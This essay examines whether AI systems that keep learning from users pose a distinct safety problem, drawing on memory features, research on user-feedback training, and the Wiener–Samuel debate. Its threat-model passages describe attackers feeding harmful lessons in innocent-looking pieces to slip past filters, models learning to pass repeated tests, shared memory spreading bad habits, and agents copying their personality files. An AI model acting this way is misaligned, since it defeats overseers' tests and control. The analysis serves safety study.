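# Whether AI systems that keep learning from their users pose a distinct safety problem

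## How a system can learn from its users

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, made of a huge number of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network text or tasks, scores its output, and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score. After enough of these shifts, the network can write an essay or repair a program. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. Engineers call a version of the model saved at one moment a checkpoint.

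Developers usually finish training a model before releasing it to the public. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the company stops changing the model's weights. The value of the tests depends on this step, because testers can vouch for the released model only if it is the same one they examined.

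A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news site that covers AI, points out that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers do train models on people's ratings, but in large batches before release.

A chatbot can greet you with your dog's name because the software around the model keeps notes. When a returning user types a question, the software fetches some of what it stored earlier and gives it to the model along with the question, and the model computes its answer from both. Transformer compares Claude's memory to a separate database that the model can access like a web link or an attached file. Deleting the database erases what the chatbot remembers about the user.

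A product with frozen weights still learns from its users through the notes it keeps. These notes change what it does next time, and some of the changes are large.

### From a frozen system to changing weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into levels by what changes in them during use and how long the change lasts. Researchers use "continual learning" to mean learning that continues after release, ideally without losing earlier abilities. To illustrate the levels, suppose a programmer corrects a coding assistant that keeps calling a payments library her company dropped in March.

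If the system is frozen in their strict sense, it handles each request independently, so the correction doesn't carry over and the next answer uses the old library again. Few products people actually use work this way.

At the first level, the system learns within a session. Her correction stays in the context window, the text the model reads with each request, so the assistant uses the right library for the rest of the afternoon. When she opens a new session, the context window is empty and the error returns.

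The second level adds storage outside the model. For example, the assistant writes a line to a file ("payments: use the new library, the old one is retired"), and the software loads that file at the start of every later session. The model's weights still don't change. Pacchiardi and colleagues include chatbot memory, systems that look up documents before answering, and "agent skills" in this level. Agent skills are files of instructions that an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a file editor) can load when a task calls for them.

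At the third level, the correction changes the weights, which are the numbers inside the network. It becomes a training example, or a score that counts against the old answer, and the weights shift so that the model is more likely to suggest the new library. The correction is not stored as a line of text that someone could find and edit. This level also includes changes to how the parts of a system connect. A single product can combine all three levels.

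The same paper puts this in one expression. Let *z* stand for everything the system carries forward at a given moment, such as earlier messages, stored notes, weights and settings, and let *x* be the new input. The answer is a random draw from the distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). After each exchange, an update rule computes a new *z* from the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so if one person types a question in January and another types the same question in June, the odds of each possible answer are the same. Once the system learns in any of these ways, the odds can differ between users and change over time.

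Safety depends a good deal on whether a change outlasts the session, because lasting changes can accumulate. A persistent update is a change to weights, stored memory, instructions or tools that outlasts the session that caused it. A self-learning system is a deployed system whose later behaviour changes persistently because of what its users did. Since changes to stored memory count, a self-learning system can contain a model whose weights stay fixed, and in 2026 that is the common case.

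Pacchiardi and colleagues also separate two things that an update might alter. Capabilities are what a system can do when it tries, such as finding a security hole in a payments page. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as refusing, flattering, telling the truth, or writing the attack for a stranger who asks. The two can change independently, so a coding assistant may become readier to exploit holes without getting better at finding them. They distinguish both from particular facts the system has stored, such as a password or a customer's billing record, and from its "affordances", meaning the tools and permissions it has. At the same level of skill, an assistant with permission to change a live website can do more damage than one without it.

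### Retraining between versions

Now suppose the company trains a new version over the summer on several million conversations, including the programmer's correction, then tests it and releases it in September. The new version uses the right library because its weights reflect her correction.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases by a developer from continual learning. They also exclude fine-tuning that a user orders, which is extra training of a finished model on examples the user chooses. They regard both as one-off acts that lack "continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience". The Oxford AIGI essay makes the same distinction with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. In the familiar arrangement, people use a fixed CodeBot for months while its developers collect feedback, then the developers train, evaluate and release a second version. In the other arrangement, CodeBot's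 weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, and these changes continue, so by month six the weights are no longer the ones anyone evaluated.

In the blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom considers a more borderline, hypothetical case, in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collects successful sessions from its coding agent Claude Code and uses them to help train a new model every month. According to nathom, this is sensible to try but is not continual learning.

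Excluding periodic retraining seems right, but because of testing rather than frequency. Retraining once a month and retraining every few hours do the same kind of thing to the weights. The difference is whether anyone examines the new checkpoint before users get it, and very short intervals leave less time for a thorough examination. The fair comparison for a self-learning system is therefore a frozen model that also learns from its users, but only when its developer retrains it and tests the result. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is hard to classify because it has updated its Composer model from production use as often as every five hours.

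### A working definition

A shorter test comes from the second post of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a six-part sequence published on the forum LessWrong. An agent is a continual learner, it proposes, if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". That is more or less a yes-or-no matter. How well an agent learns comes in degrees, and the sequence names three marks of an effective learner:

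- it undergoes persistent updates constantly, so that a large share of its experience leaves a trace, where a weak learner might digest one big batch a year;
- it picks up useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently, from few examples;
- it does not lose the abilities it already had.

Today's agents meet the basic test for continual learning but do badly on the further criteria. A file of notes on a company's code is a persistent update, so it counts in the sequence as an early form of continual learning. But according to the sequence, no one has used such files to automate any major part of AI research, and an experienced human researcher learns far more from each success or failure. In the sequence, a note also counts if a human writes it after reading through the agent's failed attempts, but it ranks lower because human effort is slow and scarce.

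The sequence differs from Pacchiardi and colleagues on how to classify learning within a single session. They treat it as its own level of continual learning. The sequence treats persistence as a spectrum, so an agent that works for months in one enormous context window has learned persistently enough to matter, even if someone eventually wipes the session. Both positions are reasonable, but the disagreement will matter more in practice as sessions get longer.

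The sequence also expands the list of what an update can change. Besides weights, context and stored memory, the list includes tools, such as a script the agent wrote and kept, and the scaffold, the program that calls the model and decides, for example, when to plan and when to act.

### Bounded, readable, shared

Two systems at the same level can still differ greatly in how much trouble their learning could cause. The third post in the sequence, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, makes three distinctions, all matters of degree.

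The first concerns how far a system can drift, where drift is the accumulated difference between the system as tested and the same system after further learning. Updates are bounded if the update rule limits drift, and unbounded otherwise. Resetting the coding assistant's weights to the tested version every night would be a crude bound. Capping a notes file at fifty lines would also crudely limit how much accumulates, although fifty badly chosen lines can still change the system's behavior a lot.

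These ways of learning also differ in whether a person can read what the system learned. The note about the payments library is plain text, but a change spread over billions of weights is unreadable unless the tools for interpreting networks improve. The Oxford AIGI essay emphasizes the practical consequence: someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

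That contrast is fair but a bit too simple. Stored memory isn't always text. The sequence describes a method called Cartridges that compresses documents into numerical vectors, which software can load as easily as a note but no human can read. Deleting text can also take persistence. According to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German-language guide to ChatGPT's settings, a user who wants to remove a fact has to correct the memory and also delete the fact's sources, including old chats, files and material in connected apps, because the system may otherwise derive it again. A readable file also provides no protection if it is one of hundreds that no one opens.

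The last distinction is between learning that stays with one user and learning that reaches others. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both stored memory and weights can work either way. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a data company's demonstration of its own product, shows learning shared between users without any change to weights. A user asks a sales agent how many orders came in during 2025. The agent answers 11,450 when the correct figure is 10,891, and the user presses thumbs-down and comments that the count looks too high. Software compares the complaint with a log of what the agent did and suggests that test orders may have been counted. An employee who knows the data confirms this and approves a rule to exclude them. Later, a different user asks about the first half of 2026. Without the rule the agent returns 5,734, and with it the agent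 returns the correct figure, 5,451. The demonstration shows that one user's complaint can change the answer another user gets, after a human reviewer approves the rule. It is weak evidence of how often such lessons help, because the data are synthetic and the vendor chose the example.

Without the reviewer, the same channel would carry bad lessons just as well as good ones. According to the third post, Claude Code already has a small-scale version of this when several copies of the agent work on one task and share a CLAUDE.md file, which holds the tool's standing notes on a project.

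These properties can occur in different combinations. Developers can attach a small set of extra trainable weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to a frozen base model. An adapter trained for one customer would be opaque and private, and removing it would restore the tested model. A text memory shared across a firm is readable and may have no bound.

### What is in use in late 2026

Memory is the form of learning that has reached the mass market. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. The feature at first relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later OpenAI added a process called "dreaming", which reviews past chats in the background and selects what to retain. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026, built for hundreds of millions of users and for histories spanning several years. Kosmo reports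 that the rollout began on 4 June with paying users in the United States, then spread to other countries and plans, and that users can inspect and correct a summary of what the system may draw on.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming" for a similar process. *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, describes how dreaming reorganises Claude's notes and corrects mistakes in them. Anthropic uses "agent memory" to mean knowledge that Claude gains from users and tasks and keeps between sessions. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that the term excludes changes to the weights, learning within a single conversation, and the summaries that Claude writes when a conversation outgrows its context window.

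Notes of this kind can greatly help or hinder a model. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), another Chinese report on the post, describes tests in which Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon out of date, and won one of the game's badges. The newer Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and rules it had checked, and won four. The models differ in many other ways, so the notes can't explain the whole difference. A separate incident is better evidence of what notes can do, because the model's weights stayed the same throughout. Claude had recorded a building's position wrongly and kept going in circles because it relied on that note. It got through the level after a round of dreaming compared the note with the original log and rewrote it.

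Coding agents also use project notes, user rules and skill files. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) says that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, and the products support this observation.

Some products do change a model's weights from use, but they are fewer and mostly sold to businesses. Inc. Russia reported in November on Trajectory, an American startup of 18 people whose customers connect an openly available model to their own application, gather data on how well it performs, and let the platform retrain it automatically. Its clients include the law-software company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia. Prime Intellect and Thinking Machines Lab offer rival platforms. Trajectory's founders stress that people keep control of the training process, which they think makes it much safer than a system that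 improves itself unsupervised. Whether this amounts to fast periodic retraining or a less supervised process depends on how closely anyone checks each new set of weights, and the founders' assurance does not settle that.

Weight updates from live use have not become normal practice for the most capable general models. The sequence attributes this to simple methods often damaging existing abilities, and to the difficulty of deciding what a messy real conversation should teach. Research still continues. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a paper of 16 November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best case. The model learned from practice problems rather than from users, and every session restarted from the original weights. Ten days after the paper,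 nobody had replicated the result.

Outsiders know much less about the ordinary retraining that goes on between releases. Because companies reveal little about how often they update their models, the Oxford AIGI essay says only that today's model is, or might be, identical to yesterday's. Kosmo notes that OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models, which suggests that it may use ordinary ones, depending on a user's settings. Transformer says only that OpenAI and Anthropic are "likely" to use small adapters to keep down the cost of updating. A user who gets a different answer in November than in October usually cannot tell whether the company changed the weights, a background process rewrote the stored memory, or someone edited the instructions.

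## The argument that such systems are a separate safety problem

The worry about machines that learn in use predates chatbots. In May 1960, *Science* published an article on the subject by Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. Four months later it published a reply from Arthur Samuel of IBM. They disagreed about what it means to control a machine that learns, and the modern argument is about much the same question.

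### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His main example was a checkers program. A simple one scores each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and the programmer fixes how much each factor counts. A learning program stops between games, works out which weighting of the factors best fits the games it won, and uses that weighting in later games. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He thought their maker therefore no longer had complete control of them.

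Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but worried that they would understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

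Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned, and it beat him. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he said, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In Burck's (1964) Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel attributed his defeats to the computer's memory, accuracy and speed. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules, and even their way of rewriting them. But he thought that someone would first have to show them how, and that this person would need a still greater understanding than before.

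Samuel and Wiener both accepted that the program outplayed its maker and that it learned by a procedure a human had written. They disagreed about whether writing the procedure gives a person control over what the machine learns from it. Samuel thought it did, because he expected control to grow along with the understanding needed to build such machines. Wiener thought these programming methods took away the designer's understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel's point about where a machine's intentions come from also does not address the problem of timing, since the owner of the bottle factory goes bankrupt even though the factory does exactly what he told it to do.

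Wiener has turned out to be closer to the truth about understanding. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, but they cannot directly read what the network has learned. Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception to his view, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck's article discusses this exception together with the Perceptron, an early machine that strengthened its own connections after successful responses. Language models are neural networks like the Perceptron. People built them without the understanding Samuel thought necessary, though the models are not copies of a brain.

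Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, he called the later fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". The complaint is fair as far as blame goes. If a company rewards a chatbot for pleasing people and it learns to flatter them, the company made that choice, but the flattery does the same harm whoever is to blame.

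The modern argument depends heavily on whether someone inspects the machine between rounds of learning, but neither man's case did. Wiener's checkers program changed its weighting between games, when a person could have inspected it.

### Four premises

Several writers have made parts of the modern argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. What users do changes the system persistently.
2. What the system learns goes beyond what they taught it.
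3. Nobody can reliably forecast or limit the next change.
4. So the checks that justified release no longer describe the system in use.

Fazl Barez and Pacchiardi and colleagues both start from persistent change, but Barez counts only changes to the weights in the Oxford AIGI essay, while Pacchiardi and colleagues and the LessWrong sequence also count stored notes. If notes count, the first premise is plainly true of products with hundreds of millions of users. But people can read and delete many of those notes, which makes it easier to limit what the system does next. Changes to the weights are much harder to read or undo, but few products make them. It would therefore be a mistake to use notes as evidence that the problem is widespread and weights as evidence that the same problem is severe.

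*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the fullest defence of the second premise. Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks, removing those that reward bad conduct and adding examples of good conduct. After release, the tasks are whatever customers bring, and the system is likely to develop the traits that help it do well at them. The post compares this to the way jobs can change people without anyone intending it. Someone rewarded for billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone in sales may get better at manipulating others.

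Barez argues that a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its skill at programming, so an update meant to improve the programming can weaken the refusals. The sequence cites a separate concern from Seth Herd that a capable model may reason about its goals and discover that they differ from what its developers intended. A system with lasting memory could keep that conclusion.

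On forecasting and limiting the next change, the sequence says that researchers poorly understand how these systems generalise from what they learn. It adds that developers can remove dangerous material from the text a model first trains on, but a model that keeps learning may pick the material up later. Developers could also filter what the model learns from users, but an attacker might then supply a harmful lesson in small pieces that each look innocent. Such an attack is easier to catch when a customer submits a whole dataset for fine-tuning, because the filter can examine all the pieces together. Barez wants formal limits on drift, but says that none exist in mature form.

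Most of these writers arrive at the fourth premise. Samuel Knoche, whom the sequence also cites, warns that continual learning breaks the assumption of frozen weights. The sequence describes the same problem as losing the "last-mover advantage". Developers have had this advantage until now because nothing users did after the final round of safety training and testing could alter the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue in the title of their paper that continual learning requires evaluating trajectories, meaning the course of a system's changes as well as any one version.

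This conclusion concerns what people know about the system. The system may have become safer since its release, but the old tests would be just as out of date. The conclusion also depends on all three earlier premises. If each lesson affected only a narrow range of behavior, testers could keep most of their results and repeat only a few tests. If someone could forecast or limit how the system changes, testers could examine the full range of likely changes before release.

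### Replies to the argument

One reply is that conversation teaches only narrow things. The programmer who corrects her assistant about a payments library tells it a fact about one company. Much of what people tell a chatbot is similarly narrow, such as a deadline, a preferred tone or a dog's name. None of this is related to malware, so an assistant that refused to write malware before a million such corrections should still refuse afterwards. I see no flaw in this argument where the system stores the fact as a note.

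It is less convincing where approval changes the weights, because the system then learns from whatever earned the approval, and the user may not know what that was. Experiments are needed to find out how far such lessons spread.

Another reply is that developers already train on what users say, so only the pace is new. If users reward flattery, training on a single batch of six months of their ratings can teach a model to flatter. On this view, the danger comes from learning from users at all, and continuous updates only bring it sooner. This reply is the hardest to answer because it defeats any version of the argument that only lists bad things users might teach. Wiener's point about time still holds, since a batch gives the developer a chance to review the data, discard some of it, test the new version and decide against releasing it.

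Developers could also test updates and reverse the bad ones. According to the sequence, companies may well keep their freely changing systems mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them. It also suggests that developers could give a model whose weights change in use a little character training each day, to reinforce the values they want, before putting it back into use. Barez points out that a system that learns from everything it meets also learns from constant testing, and may learn to pass the tests. Testers could avoid this by switching off learning in the copy they examine. Developers would still have to pay for repeated tests, and reversing an update does not undo what the system did in the meantime. Releasing only tested snapshots avoids most of these problems, but then the public is using a series of frozen models.

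Long context windows and good notes may make weight updates unnecessary. If a model can keep all the experience it needs as text, its weights can stay as they were when testers examined them. According to the sequence, readable, bounded learning will plausibly be enough to automate most white-collar jobs, an argument it attributes to a post by HunterJay. Steven Byrnes, whom it quotes, doubts that text could support more open-ended work, such as inventing a new field of knowledge and then further fields that build on it. He believes language models cannot do this at all. He thinks that if they could, they would have to change their weights, because no model could work with centuries of unfamiliar ideas held only in its context window.

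Learning stored as text may suffice for office jobs but not for the hardest research, if Byrnes is right that such research needs weight updates. The sequence predicts that open-source developers will release systems with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those systems are much more capable, other companies may feel pressure to follow. Storing learning as text is also risky, because an agent whose learned personality sits in a few files could reproduce it by copying them, without stealing any weights.

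The last reply is that ongoing learning may help with alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. A frozen model keeps its faults until someone replaces it. When one behaves badly in an unforeseen situation, developers commonly edit its instructions, whereas they could quickly retrain a learning system to handle the situation properly. Overseers could also monitor a learning system's memories if they are readable, and an honest agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better. The sequence itself raises these benefits, but cautions that methods that teach skills well may teach good conduct less well. The benefits could make a self-learning system worth having, but they don't make earlier tests reliable again, since a quick correction is also a change that nobody has tested for long.

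### Three copies of one assistant

To help decide whether the problem is distinct, suppose a company makes three copies of a coding assistant and gives them all the same user data. The frozen copy never changes and keeps no notes. The retrained copy learns from the data every six months, and the company tests each new version before releasing it. The live copy changes after every exchange. A risk is distinct if it appears, or grows markedly, only in the live copy.

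It is hard to give the three copies the same data because people react to the answers they get. Once the copies differ, their conversations will differ too. The company could record one set of conversations and feed it to all three, which would isolate the effect of the update schedule. But this would miss any harm that builds up as users and the assistant respond to each other's changes. To detect that harm, the company would have to give each copy a separate but similar group of users.

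Some risks clearly fail the test. A stranger can claim to be a security professional and talk any of the three systems into writing malware in a single session. If users reward agreement over accuracy, the two systems that learn from them may learn to flatter, while the frozen copy is unaffected. Learning from users is enough to cause that problem, even without continuous updates.

Loss of safeguards is a familiar risk that continuous updates can make worse. Both learning copies might become more likely to help with attacks, but the company has a chance to notice this in the retrained copy before release, while users may be the first to discover it in the live copy. How much worse this makes the risk depends on the quality of the company's tests. If the tests miss the problem, the retrained copy's release exposes every user to it at once and it remains for six months, whereas the live copy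 might unlearn it.

Other risks depend on the live copy's way of learning:

- An attacker can try to plant a lesson, ask a question the next morning to see whether it worked, and adjust the next attempt. Against the retrained copy, each attempt could take six months, and the company can study the data first.
- A test can itself change the live copy. Testing the frozen copy changes nothing, and the company can leave test sessions out of the retrained copy's data.
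- If many instances of the live copy share memory or weight updates, a bad habit can spread among them while they are working. With the retrained copy, it can spread only through a new version that the company has had a chance to test.

These routes to harm are new, although the harms, such as malware or deception, are familiar. The new routes are the strongest reason to treat the problem as distinct, especially for systems that share what they learn between users. If a system kept what it learned from each user separate, an attacker could usually corrupt only their own assistant.

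Real products don't always match one of the three copies. A chatbot that has frozen weights but rewrites its own memory behaves partly like the live copy, though its memory may be easier to inspect. Cursor's Composer falls between the retrained copy and the live one. Which it resembles more depends on how much testing Cursor can do between updates.

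## Learning facts, learning a task and becoming more capable in general

The argument's second premise was that a system learns more than its users teach it. Whether this is true of capabilities depends on what the system has learned. Memorising a customer's database names does not make a coding assistant better at designing a virus. But if talking to customers made it better at everything, it would soon be more capable than its release tests showed, even in fields no customer had mentioned.

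### Four kinds of learning and how to test for them

The simplest thing a system can learn from a conversation is a fact about the user, such as which payments library her company uses. A tester can check whether the system has learned it by opening a new session and asking a question whose answer depends on that fact, then asking the same question to a copy that has never interacted with her. If the system has learned the fact, it should answer correctly and the copy should not.

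A preference about style, such as wanting short answers without greetings, needs a different test. The old and new versions of the system both answer requests on subjects the user hasn't raised before, and she picks the answer she prefers without knowing which version wrote it. If she picks the new version about half the time, it has learned nothing about her taste.

An assistant that has learned a task should do better on new examples of it. After months of repairing a company's failing tests, it should fix more of the next fifty than a frozen copy would. The examples must be new because the assistant could otherwise look up an old answer. A comparison meant to show whether the model itself improved should also give the frozen copy the same project notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post about giving models better memories and documentation, similarly distinguishes having the right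 information from being more intelligent. According to the post, notes provide only information, and real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models.

A system becomes more capable in general when it improves on tasks unlike those it learned from. To show this after a year of coding work, the assistant would have to outscore its frozen copy in a subject such as contract law or organic chemistry, on questions the testers chose in advance. Even then, a higher score may only reflect better formatting. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post on how models learn from scores, mentions attempts that fail only because the model left out the box around its final answer. A model that learns to include the box will score higher on every exam that requires one, without getting any better at chemistry.

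### How much a rating can teach

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. A million ratings therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than the size of most photographs on a phone.

Ratings reach that ceiling only if users approve and disapprove equally often. Suppose that just 2% of the ratings are negative. A thumbs-up is then so predictable that it says almost nothing. The average information per rating, known as its entropy, is

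−0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits.

A million such ratings carry about 141,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 3,000-word plain text file. The 20,000 complaints supply about four-fifths of this, because each complaint carries 5.6 bits and each approval only 0.03. The useful amount is smaller, because some ratings are easy to predict from the conversation and others reflect a slow connection or an accidental tap.

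The same limit applies to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. A model may write many pages and get back a single score. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a manual for a library of training software, says the usual methods yield roughly one bit of information per attempt.

Ratings can still change a model a lot, because bringing out an ability it already has takes far less information than teaching it a new one. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.6 billion weights on school maths problems while letting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, change. The model made about 90,000 attempts, each scored right or wrong, so the scores carried at most 11 kilobytes of information, less than the million ratings in the example. After training, it solved 91% of the problems in a separate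 test set.

The size of this gain is unclear. The text of the paper gives 76% as the model's score before training, but the table of results gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. The effect is clearer on harder problems. In a second experiment, training 13 numbers raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 numbers take up only 26 bytes, which is too little to store the mathematical knowledge needed, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues mention that models in this family may have seen similar problems in their original training.

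*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information is needed to adapt a model to a task by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. For maths, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes were often enough. Models that had only had their first training on text could need megabytes or gigabytes to perform well, while models that had also had later training needed far less. Released chatbots have had that later training, so a small amount of added information may improve their performance on a task considerably.

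However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not what it took to find it. There may be a ten-kilobyte adjustment that would make a chatbot excellent at some task, but finding it could take far more than ten kilobytes of feedback.

The blog post on learning from scores, which its author labels speculative, tries to explain why so few bits can have such a large effect. Ordinary training on text gives the model information about every next word, but most of those words have little to do with whether a task succeeds, whereas a score gives one bit about exactly that. The post therefore predicts a sharp gain on the scored task, with little effect or a slight decline elsewhere. It also predicts that the method will fail on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, because then there is nothing to reward. If that is right, 18 kilobytes of ratings could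 improve a skill the model partly has, but they could not teach it a language it had never seen and would be a poor way to make it more capable in general.

Users can also write corrections, which carry much more information than ratings. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, but ordinary text is predictable, so its tokens carry far less. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) uses a figure of roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, a 20-token correction carries 60 bits, over 400 times as much as the average rating in the example. A correction can also explain what went wrong, for instance that the refund total ignores tax.

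Much of this may never be stored in the weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on continual learning, calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B has 0.075 bits of storage capacity per token of training text.

### Learning from the user's next message

To train a model on written complaints, a developer needs a way to turn them into weight changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a way to do this without ratings or a separate model to judge the answers. The method relies on the model often being able to fix its answer after reading the complaint.

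In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Training then goes as follows:

1. While the model writes its answer, the software records the probability it gave each token.
2. The user replies.
3. The software gives the same model the original request again, with the user's reply attached and labelled as a future message. The model does not write a new answer. It computes how probable each token of the old answer would have been if it had known what the user would say.
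4. The software compares the two probabilities for each token.
5. Training raises the probability of tokens that became likelier in hindsight and lowers the probability of those that became less likely. It does this for the original request alone, so that next time the model gives the better answer without needing the complaint.

The comparison in step 4 is the logarithm of a ratio:

*A*ᵢ = log [ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ]

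Here π is the probability the model assigns, *x* is the conversation up to and including the request, *o* is the user's reply, *y*ᵢ is one token of the answer and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. In an invented example, the model gives the comma after "yes" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.03 in hindsight. The ratio is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3, so training makes the comma much less likely. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message gives no information about the email. The ratios stay close to one and their logarithms close to zero, so the weights barely change.

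The model learns from the user's words as it understands them, without anyone supplying a correct answer, so it must already be able to use a correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from malicious feedback.

For their main test, they took logs of 14,000 real conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. These gave about 50,000 exchanges. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in the logs, so the models in the experiment learned from people's reactions to other models. Because all the training used old logs, the experiment is closer to the retrained copy in the earlier comparison than to the live one.

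The table gives scores for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Higher is better.

| Model and training | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
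| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, filtered conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 51.2 |

The method improved chat and instruction-following in every case, but its effect on other abilities is less clear. The larger Qwen model gained a little in maths and knowledge from the filtered conversations, but not from a random sample. The smaller Qwen gained 8.2 points in chat and lost 1.2 in maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, changed by at most 1.8 points on any of these benchmarks. The abstract's claim that training improves models "without regressing other capabilities" holds for both Olmo versions and for the larger Qwen on filtered data, but not for the smaller Qwen or for the larger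 one trained on random conversations. These results are reasonable evidence that models can learn from users how to answer, but thin evidence that they become more capable in general, since the largest gain in knowledge was 0.8 points.

For the last row, the researchers trained the smaller model only to imitate the answers in the logs, and its chat score halved. The paper reports a decline on every benchmark, but its table shows a rise in creative writing. Earlier analysis had found that users were dissatisfied in more than half of these conversations, so the model was copying many answers that people had disliked. Conversation logs alone are therefore not enough to improve a model, and the training method has to separate good answers from bad ones.

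Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, built over 150,000 pairs of better and worse responses from raw spoken conversations, using labels supplied by an AI. A model trained this way learns the labelling AI's judgement of the conversation, which may differ from the user's. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary user feedback is good enough to learn from. Situational Intelligence's *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an abstract on a website that collects research, challenges recent findings that such feedback is noisy and hard to use.

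Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt to one person. A second model played a user who liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and it also judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. In a longer run, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

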